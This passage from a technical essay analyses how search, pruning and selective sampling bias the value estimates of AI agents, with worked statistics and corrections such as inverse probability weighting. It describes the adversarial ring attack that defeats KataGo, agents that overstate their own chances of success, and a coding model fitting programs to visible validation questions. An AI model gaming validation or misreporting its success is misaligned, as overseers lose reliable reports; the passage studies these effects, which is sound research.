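If a node gets a second run only after a success, the 500 bad nodes produce 55 successes in 550 runs, and the 500 good nodes produce 375 in 750. This pushes the pooled rate up to 430/1,300, or 0.331, because good nodes get more runs and so have more influence on the label. Running each node until its first success pushes the rate down, because a bad node needs ten runs on average and a good one needs two. The pooled rate is then two successes in twelve runs, or 0.167.

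| Rule for extra runs | Identical nodes, equal weight | Identical nodes, weighted by runs | Mixed nodes, equal weight | Mixed nodes, weighted by runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run only after a success | 0.195 | 0.300 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| Run until the first success | 0.516 | 0.300 | 0.474 | 0.167 |

The correct value is 0.30 throughout. For mixed nodes, the error under run weighting also has a simple form. If $\mu$ now varies from node to node,

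$$\frac{E[N\mu]}{E[N]}-E[\mu]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,\mu)}{E[N]},$$

which is the earlier formula with the sign reversed and the true value in place of the average. A search that favours good branches therefore tends to bias node-weighted labels down and run-weighted labels up. A developer who wants to know the direction of the error has to know how the training code weights the data as well as how the search explores.

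A real network always pools similar states to some extent. The less information a prompt contains for distinguishing good nodes from bad ones, the more the mixed columns apply.

### The hot stove effect

An underrated branch loses the runs that would correct its value, while an overrated branch keeps getting them, as also happens when a value model decides which runs to stop. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and offered it as an alternative explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change.

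With R, 70% of nodes fail on their first run and keep an average of 0. The other 30% start at 1, and one more run brings their expected average down to 0.65. If the search adds nine runs after a success instead of one, that average falls to 0.37, close to the true value of 0.3, but the nodes that failed stay at 0. The average over all nodes drops from 0.195 to 0.111. More search makes the node-weighted label worse because the extra runs only correct overestimates.

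A search can bias values downward even if it never abandons a branch entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends the theory to learners who take fewer samples after a poor start. In one example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. A starting average of 1 shrinks to an expected 0.17, while a starting average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Overall, the final average is expected to be −0.14, and 59% of learners end below zero.

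The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and eventually disappears if the learner keeps sampling. It changes sign if the learner takes more samples after bad results than after good ones, as an engineer might when double-checking failures. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start with the correct distribution of possible values and give small samples less weight. These learners' estimates are right on average. But when the distributions are normal, more than half of them still fall below the overall mean, balanced by a minority of higher estimates.

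#### Evidence of early lock-in

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this behaviour in 7-billion-parameter language models trained to play five-armed bandit games. At each step, the models were given the number of times they had tried each arm and its average reward. One version was trained on worked examples of a UCB rule. Others were trained by reinforcement learning, using either the game's rewards or a reward for matching the UCB rule's choices. The test was 64 games of 300 steps, and the researchers counted the games in which a model never chose the best arm again after a given step.

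| Player | Never chose the best arm again from step 50 (%) | From step 150 (%) | Share of all choices that were the best arm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.1 |
| Trained on worked examples | 6.2 | 6.2 | 81.3 |
| Rewarded by payoffs | 1.6 | 4.7 | 79.8 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 7.8 | 9.4 | 85.7 |
| UCB rule itself | 3.1 | 4.7 | 80.6 |
| Greedy rule | 25.0 | 25.0 | 71.7 |

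Training improved the models' average performance but also made them more likely to abandon the best arm permanently. Within a game, the trained models tended to choose the best arm either almost always or almost never. The percentages are based on only 64 games, so 9.4% is six games, and the differences between training methods are uncertain. The pattern across trained models is more convincing than any single row.

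The model that did best on average nearly always used an altered UCB formula in its written reasoning, which explains how it gave up on arms. In the standard formula, the bonus for an arm is $C\sqrt{\ln t/N}$, where $t$ is the current step, $N$ is the number of times the player has tried the arm and $C$ is a constant, here 0.5. An arm with one trial has a bonus of 0.99 at step 50 and 1.19 at step 300, so the player eventually returns to it. The model replaced $t$ with $N+1$. The bonus for an arm with one trial then stays at 0.42 however long the game lasts, so a single bad payoff can rule the arm out permanently.

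This supports the first half of the hot stove effect, that early bad luck can end exploration of a good option. Chen and colleagues measured choices, not value labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much a value model trained on such games would underrate the abandoned options.

A similar pattern appears in research on agents that improve their own software. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a coding model repeatedly rewrite a *harness*, the program that controls what a language model sees and which tools it uses, to answer questions about videos. After a change raised the validation score, the coding model tried the same kind of change again 77% of the time, compared with 8% after a loss or a tie. Yet the scores were so noisy that the process detected fewer than one in five real improvements of one percentage point. *VHarness-SRSI* calls the result an "early-experience trap", in which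 one unlucky early test leads the coding model to abandon a useful idea.

### Passing values up the tree

A tree search also has to combine the values of several branches into a value for the state above them. Suppose the search has tried S 90 times and R 10 times from the starting state, and its estimates of 0.80 for S and 0.30 for R are correct. Averaging the two branches equally gives the starting state a value of 0.55. Weighting them by visits gives 0.75, and taking the maximum gives 0.80.

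Each of these numbers is the correct value of a different policy. One policy picks a branch at random, one picks each branch as often as the search did, and one always picks the better branch. The deployed agent may follow none of them.

*Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these rules in one system, an agent that plans routes through phone apps on a stored map of screens and buttons. The search weights each button's value by its visits, but the labels for the value model weight all available buttons equally. Qin, Yue and colleagues chose equal weights deliberately. When every button has a predictable effect and the reward is pass or fail, an agent with the exact values of random play can reach the goal, if a route exists, by always picking the button with the highest value. The labels are still poor estimates of the agent's success. If one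 button in five leads straight to the goal and the others lead nowhere, the screen is labelled 0.2, even though an agent that always presses the right button would always succeed.

In *A0C*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) adapted AlphaZero's method to tasks with continuous actions, such as swinging up a pendulum. They labeled each state with the highest action value at the root of its search tree, so that bad moves tried only for information wouldn't drag the label down. They decided against an average weighted by visits because their trees were small and a sizeable share of the visits were exploratory. They considered the final outcome of the episode unbiased but noisy.

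Taking the maximum of noisy estimates biases the value upward. Suppose five actions are available from R, each has a true value of 0.30, and the search tries each one four times. The highest of the five averages has an expected value of 0.57. With 40 tries per action, it is still 0.39. This bias is called the *optimizer's curse*, and it arises because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error is positive. In a deep tree the error can build up, because each level takes the maximum of numbers that are already too high.

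Uneven exploration partly remedies the curse, because a search that keeps returning to the leading action tests the estimate most in need of checking. In the two-branch example, sending the third run to the leading branch gave a highest average of 0.44, compared with 0.51 if that run had always gone to the first branch. The curse also matters less when the environment is predictable and outcomes are observed, because a sequence of actions that succeeded once will succeed again. This applies to some of the maximum labels in *QLASS*, but not to a live database where customers are writing to the table, or to a tree whose leaf values are a network's predictions.

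The same curse appeared in the harness experiments, where it is called "champion inflation". The current best program is kept because it has the highest validation score so far, so that score probably includes some luck. Each new candidate then has to beat an inflated score, which makes real improvements look smaller than they are. In one 50-round run, the validation score rose by 8.5 points, from 66.2% to 74.7%, but accuracy on questions outside the search rose by only 5.0 points. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the coding model tailoring its programs to questions it could see, so the 3.5-point difference doesn't measure the curse alone.

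#### Error that more search can't remove

A search that never tries some actions has a further source of error. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, separate the two in a system for chess and Go where a language model proposes moves and the tree search considers only those. The value of a position, $\tilde V$, is the average over all simulations from it. Let $V^*$ be the value under best play with every legal move available, and $\tilde V^*$ the value under best play with only the proposed moves. Then the total error is at most

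$$|\tilde V-V^*|\;\le\;\underbrace{|\tilde V-\tilde V^*|}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{|\tilde V^*-V^*|}_{\text{pruning error}}.$$

The proven bound on the estimation error has two parts. The first is proportional to the number of proposed moves divided by the square root of the number of simulations, so running a hundred times as many simulations makes it ten times smaller. The second comes from the evaluator that scores positions at the search's depth limit, and it shrinks with deeper search but not with more simulations. The pruning error depends only on which moves the language model left out, so running more simulations doesn't reduce it.

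Pruning can still improve the overall result, because searching fewer moves reduces estimation error. On three-move checkmate puzzles, the pruned search solved 74% with 50 simulations, while an ordinary search over all moves solved 33% with 10,000. On eight-move puzzles, the figures were 43% and 0%. These scores suggest that the language model usually kept the important moves, though they don't measure value error.

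Whether pruning raises or lowers a value depends on whose moves are missing. Removing a player's own options can only lower the value of best play for that player, and removing the opponent's replies can only raise it. A chess move looks safer than it is if the search never considers the reply that refutes it. The database agent has no opponent, so pruning its actions can't by itself make the search overstate the value of best play. The search could still overstate what the deployed agent will achieve if that agent sometimes takes actions the search left out.

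## Are value models overconfident in rarely visited risky states?

They can be, but selection can push the value of a risky state in either direction.

Value models may be overconfident in these states because their training data leaves out failures. When the pipeline drops stopped runs, R's label rises from 0.30 to 0.49. A search that seeks high values then favours states the model overrates. Where no run has ever finished, the network extrapolates from more familiar states, and a competent agent's data comes mostly from successes.

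Value models may instead be too cautious about rarely visited risky states because of the hot stove effect. A search abandons branches that do badly by chance, so it corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Recording stopped runs as failures also lowers labels, to 0.27 for R.

### What decides the direction

The treatment of stopped runs matters most for states that have labels. If every run continues to its outcome, this source of error disappears.

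It also matters whether the agent returns to a state it has overrated. A search that favors high-value states tends to revisit the ones it has overrated, which exposes the error if the search lets the runs finish. But an overrated state can still rank below the alternatives. R's estimated value of 0.49 is well above its true value but well below the value of S, so the search is unlikely to return to it. The error causes trouble later, when the agent can't copy the database and starts the live edit expecting roughly even odds.

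For states with few labels or none, the direction depends on which other states the network treats as similar. Suppose an agent sends 990 runs to S and 10 to R, and the network can't tell the two apart. It predicts the pooled success rate for both:

$$\frac{990\times0.8+10\times0.3}{1000}=0.795.$$

That is almost exactly right for S and far too high for R. A calibration test compares predicted success rates with actual ones. It would show no error on these 1,000 runs, because the agent predicts 0.795 and succeeds 79.5% of the time.

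The same process can make a network's value estimates too low. If the agent breaks a table and then restores it from a backup, the database is safe again, but the agent's prompt is full of error messages that usually precede failure. A network trained on few successful recoveries would probably underestimate this state's value.

### Rare failures and short records

Small samples cause a different problem from bias. If an agent starting from a particular state destroys the customer records in 2% of runs and otherwise succeeds, the chance that 20 runs include no failure is $0.98^{20}$, or 0.67. If many states were like this one, two-thirds of them would have a label of 1.00 and the rest would average 0.94. The average over all of them would be the correct 0.98, so the labels are unbiased even though most of them are too high.

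At 95% confidence, twenty clean runs also rule out only failure rates above about 14%, the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{20}=0.05$. Ruling out rates above 2% would take 149 clean runs.

An agent that seeks the highest predicted values will favor states whose outcomes were good by luck. Suppose it can take a familiar route that has succeeded in 98% of thousands of runs, or any of 50 unfamiliar routes that each have a true success rate of 90% and have been tried 20 times. On average, six of the unfamiliar routes will have a perfect record by chance. An agent that chooses by these labels will take one of those six and fail five times as often as it would on the familiar route.

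A network can reduce this error by pooling data from similar routes. The 50 unfamiliar routes have 1,000 runs between them, with about 100 failures, so a network that treats them as similar would predict 0.90 for each, while one that memorises individual labels would predict 1.00 for any route that happened to have no failures.

Pruning makes records without failures more common. The monitor that stops 60% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones lowers a 2% failure rate to 0.9% among the finished runs. The chance that 20 finished runs include no failure then rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

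An error of 0.02 would be hard to notice in most tests of a value model. But if losing the customer records costs as much as 1,000 successful migrations earn, a state with a 2% risk of losing them has an expected value of about −19 successful migrations, and a label of 1.00 makes it look like a sure gain.

### The attacks on KataGo

Nobody appears to have varied pruning alone and then measured how a value model's error changes with how often the agent visited each state. The available evidence mixes selection with other causes of error, including unfamiliar problems, flawed training and opponents who look for mistakes.

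KataGo is a striking case. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacking program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and learning only from its own moves. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play better than any human. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The attacker is not a good Go player and loses to human amateurs.

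KataGo was clearly overconfident in states from which it was likely to lose. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its predictions became about as accurate as in ordinary self-play only 40 to 50 moves from the end. The attacker's own network was less confident and changed its estimate more gradually.

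Missing outcomes are an unlikely explanation, because KataGo plays lost games to the end. Poor coverage is more plausible. If KataGo can't attack a ring of stones effectively, neither can its opponent in self-play, so the games contain few examples of the danger.

To try to remedy this, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the improved program, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

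In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. One trained KataGo for nine rounds against successive attackers. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The team trained the transformer from scratch on games it played against itself. All three programs remained vulnerable to versions of the ring attack, even when they searched 65,536 positions per move.

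| Defence | Games won by an attacker trained against it (%) |
|---|---|
| Some games start from ring positions | 56 |
| Nine rounds against successive attackers | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 78 |

The nine-round defence is the most informative about rare visits. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker, so rings came up often. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, but a new attacker that used less than 5% as much computation as the defence won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. More visits to dangerous states corrected the values there, but the network failed to generalise to slightly different rings, whatever role selection played at the start.

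Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since an opponent with identical habits may discourage exploration. They didn't train a comparable program without self-play, so the experiments don't isolate its effect. Attackers have no use for positions that KataGo wrongly evaluates as lost, so the attacks show that severe overestimates exist but not whether they are more common than underestimates.

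### Values compared with exact solutions

Small games allow a fairer test because a solver can calculate the result of perfect play from any position. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used solvers for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. They compared AlphaZero's labels, which come from the final results of games, with those of approximate value iteration, which come from the network's own estimate of the best position reachable in one move.

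Both methods trained on the same number of positions. The test positions, 1,500 from Connect Four and 445 from Hex, came from random games, so most were unlike those in skilled play. On these positions, the labels computed by looking one move ahead produced more accurate values, even when AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move. AlphaZero's search also made fewer mistakes against a perfect opponent when it used these values in place of its own.

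The study reports absolute error, which treats a value 0.2 too high the same as one 0.2 too low, so the size of the gap doesn't measure overconfidence. Some of AlphaZero's error may also arise because its labels record the results of its own exploratory play, while the solver assumes perfect play. If AlphaZero often loses a position that perfect players win, its value would count as an error even if the label was right for AlphaZero. Exploration also differed, as value iteration made random moves 30% of the time. The results separate early positions from late ones but don't show whether error differs between common and rare positions.

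Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors may partly cancel in games where players alternate. A position overrated for one player is underrated for the other, so the error changes sign with each step back through the game. If they are right, values learned in board games may be more accurate than those learned by an agent working alone, such as the database agent, which has no opponent whose turn would reverse the sign.

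A chess project shows how leaving out some states can damage the labels of others. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a design that excluded the late stages of very long games from the main training data and searched them less deeply. The program then often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the move limit. The design labeled those unfinished games with the value from a shallow search, and the poor labels made the program even worse at converting advantages into wins. The developers then added a full search at the move limit and returned endgame positions to the training data. This resembles the feedback loop that pruning could create, although the account doesn't establish whether the values were too high or too low.

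### Actions missing from the data

Concern about overestimation goes back furthest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log without acting. Overestimation arises because labels take the maximum estimated value over possible next actions. Suppose every logged action from S leads to success 80% of the time, and the network guesses 0.9 for a shortcut from S that never appears in the log and works only 30% of the time. The state before S then gets a label of 0.9. An agent learning by trial and error could take the shortcut and see it fail, but an offline learner can't, and neither can an agent whose monitor stops every attempt.

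Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed remedies such as Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the values of unlogged actions, and Implicit Q-Learning, which never evaluates them. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods assume value estimates are less accurate where data are scarce. They test this assumption directly in *Searching Beyond the Data*.

They study the drafting stage of the video game *Heroes of the Storm*, in which two teams take turns choosing five heroes each before a match. A network trained on 1.87 million drafts by human players predicts who will win, and a tree search looks for teams that the network rates highly. The search often picks combinations of heroes that are rare in the training data. In 63% of its teams, some combination of three heroes had appeared together fewer than 25 times in training, compared with 5% of human teams.

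They used 260,539 later matches between human players to test whether the network was less accurate on rare teams. For each team, they isolated the part of the prediction that depended on how the heroes combined, then measured how much of that predicted effect appeared in the results. A score of 1 means the predicted effects were the right size, and a lower score means they were exaggerated. Rare teams scored 0.92 and common ones 0.87, so the network exaggerated slightly for both, and no more for rare teams.

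The network did overestimate the teams with the highest predicted combination effects. In the top tenth, win rates fell short of predictions by 1.45 percentage points for rare teams and 1.44 for common ones. This is the optimizer's curse, and here it did not depend on rarity.

The result is good evidence against a general rule that sparse data make values too high, but it doesn't rule out some extra error. The score of 0.92 doesn't reflect any error that affects all rare teams equally, because the calculation fits a separate constant for them. The estimate for the top tenth of rare teams has a standard error of 0.95 points, and the data can't exclude an extra overestimate of about 2 points. Separate networks that the researchers trained as judges overrated the rarest 1% of human teams by 4 points.

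Human players also chose all the teams in these matches, and a search might pick teams that are equally rare but worse. Segan and colleagues examined this by building simulated worlds in which every team had a known true value. Replacing the network's values with the true ones improved the search's teams by 1.6 points, so the errors did lead to worse choices. But when they trained a new network on outcomes from a simulated world, it underrated the search's teams by an average of 0.6 points, with a range from 1.8 points too low to 0.2 too high.

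In one of their preliminary tests, an ordinary training mistake made the network overconfident, though someone who saw only the finished system could easily blame the search. The network's inputs include statistics such as each hero's win rate, and in this test those statistics included the match that the network was learning to predict. With the overconfident network, the search raised its own predicted score while independent judges rated its teams lower.

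Every match in this study has a recorded outcome, so the study tests the effect of rarity without pruning. It also provides little evidence about rare disasters, because each side wins about half the time.

### Process reward models on hard problems

Several studies of language-model reasoning have compared predicted success with the results of many actual attempts. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested process reward models by having six language models finish partial solutions many times and comparing the success rates with the scores of a widely used reward model from the Qwen team. Their main measure groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between predicted and actual success.

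On MATH-500, the average gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on which language model was solving the problems. On the harder AIME problems, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. The gap was largest for a model that solved 14% of the AIME problems on a single attempt. For this model, overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error on AIME and 71% on MATH-500.

When the system used the uncalibrated scores to choose how many solutions to generate, it usually stopped after one, out of a possible 64. The smallest language model then solved 23% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 48% when it always generated 64 solutions. After Park and colleagues retrained the reward model's final layer on measured success rates from 500 questions, the language model solved 46% with the same procedure.

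Overconfidence on hard problems is consistent with values being too high in risky states, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The Qwen team used hard labels to train its reward model, which predicts whether steps are correct, not the chance of success. The reward model also has no information about which language model will finish the solution.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two of these causes. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the prediction for a partial solution, $\pi_1$ the policy that produced the training labels and $\pi_2$ the policy that will finish the solution. The error is then

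$$\hat v(s)-V^{\pi_2}(s)=\big[\hat v(s)-V^{\pi_1}(s)\big]+\big[V^{\pi_1}(s)-V^{\pi_2}(s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the network's error for the policy it learned from, and the second is the difference between the two policies' values. If the first policy would succeed 70% of the time and the second 40%, a network that predicted the first perfectly would still overestimate the second by 0.3.

The researchers trained a reward model on problems that include images, then tested it on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem, with both the original policy and a weaker one. With the original policy, the errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger on a set of geometry problems held out of training. With the weaker policy, the predictions were too high on average even for familiar kinds of problem, and the bias grew on unfamiliar ones.

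This suggests that optimism isn't built into value models. It appeared when a weaker agent relied on values learned from a stronger one. Pruning can create the same mismatch, as when the monitor rescues runs from R, but Qiao and colleagues didn't test pruning. They compared kinds of problem and didn't count visits to individual states.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Some agents estimate their own chances of success in words, without a separate value model, and these forecasts are often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for estimates before, during and after their tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026)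 also found predictions above the actual success rate with all three methods it tested. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average.

Such forecasts can influence pruning. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a language model's own judgments to decide which branches of a search to continue. They treat overconfidence as a known weakness and ask the model how much progress the latest step made, instead of how good the overall situation is. But a forecast in words usually reflects a model's general training, so we can't trace its optimism to how a pipeline selected value labels.

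*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) addresses the question more directly by training an agent on the outcomes of its own runs. The 7-billion-parameter agent performs household tasks in a text-based simulation and states its chance of success at every step. Training uses both failed and successful runs and rewards each statement according to its squared distance from the eventual outcome, so the agent does best by stating the true probability.

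Before training, the agent's average confidence was 0.475, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs. This share is lower than the 20% success rate per run because failed runs last longer and contribute more steps. After training, average confidence fell to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the version of the reward. Training that rewarded only the correct answer format left the calibration error almost unchanged, so the improvement came from training on outcomes.

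Recorded failures can therefore remove most of an agent's overconfidence, at least on average. Some of the remaining overconfidence could come from selection, because the training favoured tasks with both successes and failures, which makes hard tasks look easier. Hathidara didn't test this explanation. The trained agent was still overconfident at the steps where it was most confident.

Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent also got better at recognising difficult tasks from the first step, but on the household tasks it didn't get measurably better at telling successful attempts at a task from failing attempts at the same task. In a second text-based game it did, but only in the first few steps. This distinction matters for the database agent because S and R belong to the same task. An agent that knew only how hard the migration was would give both states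 the same chance of success.

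## Can reweighting recover the true values?

A pipeline that records each run's keep probability can correct for pruning by giving more weight to the kinds of run that rarely survive. In the warning example, the half of R's runs with a warning succeeded 10% of the time, against 50% for the others, and the monitor let only one warned run in five continue. Each surviving warned run therefore stands in for five that started. Of 1,000 runs, 10 warned runs and 250 unwarned runs finished and succeeded, so the corrected label is

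$$\frac{10\times5+250\times1}{1000}=0.30,$$

instead of the uncorrected 0.43. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. If $e(H)$ is the keep probability of a run with record $H$, the estimate from $n$ started runs is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K_iY_i}{e(H_i)}.$$

It works because, when outcomes are missing at random, the survivors among runs with the same record succeed as often as the runs that stopped. Dividing by the keep probability then restores the missing share:

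$$E\!\left[\frac{KY}{e(H)}\right]=E\!\left[\frac{e(H)\,E[Y\mid H]}{e(H)}\right]=E[Y].$$

The division also requires coverage, since a keep probability of zero has no inverse.

A common variant divides by the total of the weights instead of by $n$. In the example, that total is 100 × 5 + 500 = 1,000, so the answer is the same. This variant needs only the finished runs and their keep probabilities, so it works even if the pipeline deleted the stopped runs. In training, it means multiplying each finished run's squared error by its weight, which leaves the labels at 0 or 1.

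### Correcting for a different policy

Importance sampling applies the same idea when the training policy chose actions at different rates from the policy the owners will deploy. Suppose the database agent went to S 90% of the time in training, but will go to S and R equally often in use. Its success rate in training was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Weighting each run by the probability of its action in use divided by the probability in training, 0.5/0.9 for S and 0.5/0.1 for R, changes the estimate to 0.55, the deployed agent's true value.

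For a longer run, the probability of the whole sequence is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment responds in the same way under both policies, so its terms cancel in the ratio. Let $\pi$ be the target policy, $b$ the policy that chose the actions in training and $k_t$ the probability that the monitor lets the run continue past step $t$. The weight of a run that finishes after $T$ steps is

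$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)\,k_t}.$$

The product starts at the state being labeled, so R's label doesn't depend on how the agent reached R. It also means that states near the end of a run need few factors.

Multiplying the ratios is a serious problem for states near the beginning of a run. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes how the variance of the cumulative ratio can grow exponentially with the run's length, an effect known as the "curse of horizon".

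Suppose an agent has two actions at every step. The training policy picks between them at random, while the target policy picks the first action 80% of the time. The ratios of target to training probability are 1.6 for the first action and 0.4 for the second. They average 1, but their squares average 1.36, so over 40 steps the mean squared weight grows to about 220,000. A typical run, with 20 of each action, has a weight of 0.00013. About one run in 11,000 takes the first action 32 times or more, and these runs have weights above 2,200 and carry more than half of the total weight.

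A set of 1,000 runs usually contains none of them. Without them, the estimate averages less than half the true value, even if the actions have no effect on success. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, the plain importance sampling estimate converges to zero as runs get longer. The estimator is still unbiased because rare, enormous overestimates bring its average up to the true value.

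Dividing by the total of the weights doesn't solve the problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that the number of runs this version needs can still double with every extra step. Another refinement weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. That can help when rewards arrive throughout the task, but in a pass-or-fail task the only reward comes at the end, so its weight still depends on every decision.

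Weights for pruning are easier to control than weights for a changed policy, because the developer sets the keep probabilities. If a monitor lets a run past each of 40 checks with probability 0.9, only 1.5% of runs finish, and each finished run has a weight of 68. Guaranteeing every run an overall keep probability of at least 0.2 limits each weight to at most 5.

### What clipping costs

Developers often clip large weights, as Schramm and colleagues did in their correction for relabeled goals. Clipping can make a label too low or too high, depending on what the code divides by. If the pipeline in the warning example caps weights at 2, R's label becomes (10 × 2 + 250)/1,000 = 0.27, which is too low. If it divides by the total of the clipped weights instead, the label becomes 270/700 = 0.39, which is too high.

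In exchange for a bias of 0.03, the cap reduces the variance per started run from 0.41 to 0.22 in the version that divides by the number of runs. Clipping therefore lowers the mean squared error of a label based on fewer than about 210 started runs, but raises it when there are more. A value network averages over many labels, which cancels much of the noise but none of the shared bias, so a cap that suits one label may be too strict for training a network.

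### Two chances to be right

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a prediction. Let $\hat m(H)$ be the predicted success rate for runs with record $H$, and $\hat e(H)$ the keep probability that the analyst assumes. Each started run contributes

$$\varphi=\hat m(H)+\frac{K}{\hat e(H)}\big(Y-\hat m(H)\big).$$

A stopped run contributes its prediction. A finished run contributes its prediction plus an enlarged correction for the prediction's error. If $m(H)$ and $e(H)$ are the true values, the remaining bias for runs with that record is

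$$E[\varphi\mid H]-m(H)=\left(1-\frac{e(H)}{\hat e(H)}\right)\big(\hat m(H)-m(H)\big).$$

The bias disappears if either the keep probabilities or the predictions are right. For example, a predictor that ignores warnings might give every run from R the survivors' average of 0.43. The label is still 0.30 if the keep probabilities are correct. It is also 0.30 if the predictions are right but the analyst uses a keep probability of 0.4 for warned runs instead of the true 0.2. With both mistakes, the label is 0.38.

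In an agent pipeline, the value model can supply the predicted outcomes for stopped runs. Some runs that look hopeless continue anyway, and their actual outcomes show how far off the predictions are. This fixes the main weakness of recording predicted outcomes.

The two chances apply only to the prediction and the keep probability. The formula still requires coverage and a record that accounts for any connection between pruning and outcomes. If an engineer stops runs because of complaints that the log omits, the omission can make both the predictor and the keep probabilities wrong.

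*Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) reviews the same property for long sequences of decisions. Its weights divide how often the target policy would visit a state by how often that state appears in the data. This avoids the long product of action ratios, as long as the next state depends only on the current state and action. These weights help less with a language agent whose prompt contains its whole history. Only one sequence of actions and responses can lead to such a prompt, so the ratio of visits equals the long product again.

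The ratio of visits can also be extremely large. Mehrabi and Wager give the example of a queue whose target policy attracts more arrivals than the policy that produced the data. Long queues are rare in the data but more common under the target policy, and the ratio has no upper limit. Because ordinary doubly robust estimates can be brittle in such cases, Mehrabi and Wager clip the ratio. Suitable clipping greatly improved accuracy in their simulations.

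Clipping does less harm here than in plain weighting because it matters only where the prediction is wrong. If the value model predicts 0.2 for warned runs instead of 0.1 and is right about the others, its predictions alone give R a label of 0.35. Corrections with weights capped at 2 lower the label to 0.33, and corrections with the full weights of 5 lower it to 0.30. Mehrabi and Wager's guarantees also assume that the predictions and ratios come from separate training data. If the corrections used the value model's own training runs and it had memorised their outcomes, there would be almost no errors to correct.

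### When pruning is worth its noise

Pruning saves computation, but the large weights on the surviving runs add noise. As *From Weighting to Modeling* points out, a doubly robust estimate reduces variance by predicting rewards but doesn't directly address the variance that comes from the weights. With correct predictions and keep probabilities, the variance per started run is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)=\mathrm{Var}\big(m(H)\big)+E\!\left[\frac{m(H)\big(1-m(H)\big)}{e(H)}\right].$$

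For the warning example, this variance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.09/0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.39, only slightly better than the 0.41 from plain inverse weighting. A complete run has a variance of 0.21. Since pruning lets 60% of runs finish, it should be compared with 60% as many complete runs, which would give a variance of 0.21/0.6 = 0.35. That is lower than 0.39, so the monitor would do better to start fewer runs and finish them all.

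| Warned runs kept | Share of all runs finished | Variance per started run | Variance if the same computation pays for complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Keeping 60% of warned runs is slightly better than not pruning. But the table leaves out the computation used by the shared opening, the steps every run takes before the monitor can detect a warning. If the opening takes more than three-eighths of a complete run's computation, the 60% rule loses its advantage too.

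The probability of keeping a run should depend on how uncertain its outcome is, not only on its expected value. For runs that take the same resources to finish, the best probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, which is 0.3 for warned runs and 0.5 for the others. The 60% rule does well because the ratio of these is 0.6. A run with a 90% chance of success is as predictable as one with a 10% chance, so an efficient monitor would stop both equally often.

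The calculation changes when one outcome is ruinous. In the earlier example, a run has a 2% chance of losing the customer records, a loss that counts as much as 1,000 successes. The standard deviation of the outcome is about 140, hundreds of times larger than for an ordinary pass-or-fail run, so the monitor should almost never stop such a run, even though it will probably succeed.

### Stopping runs by lottery

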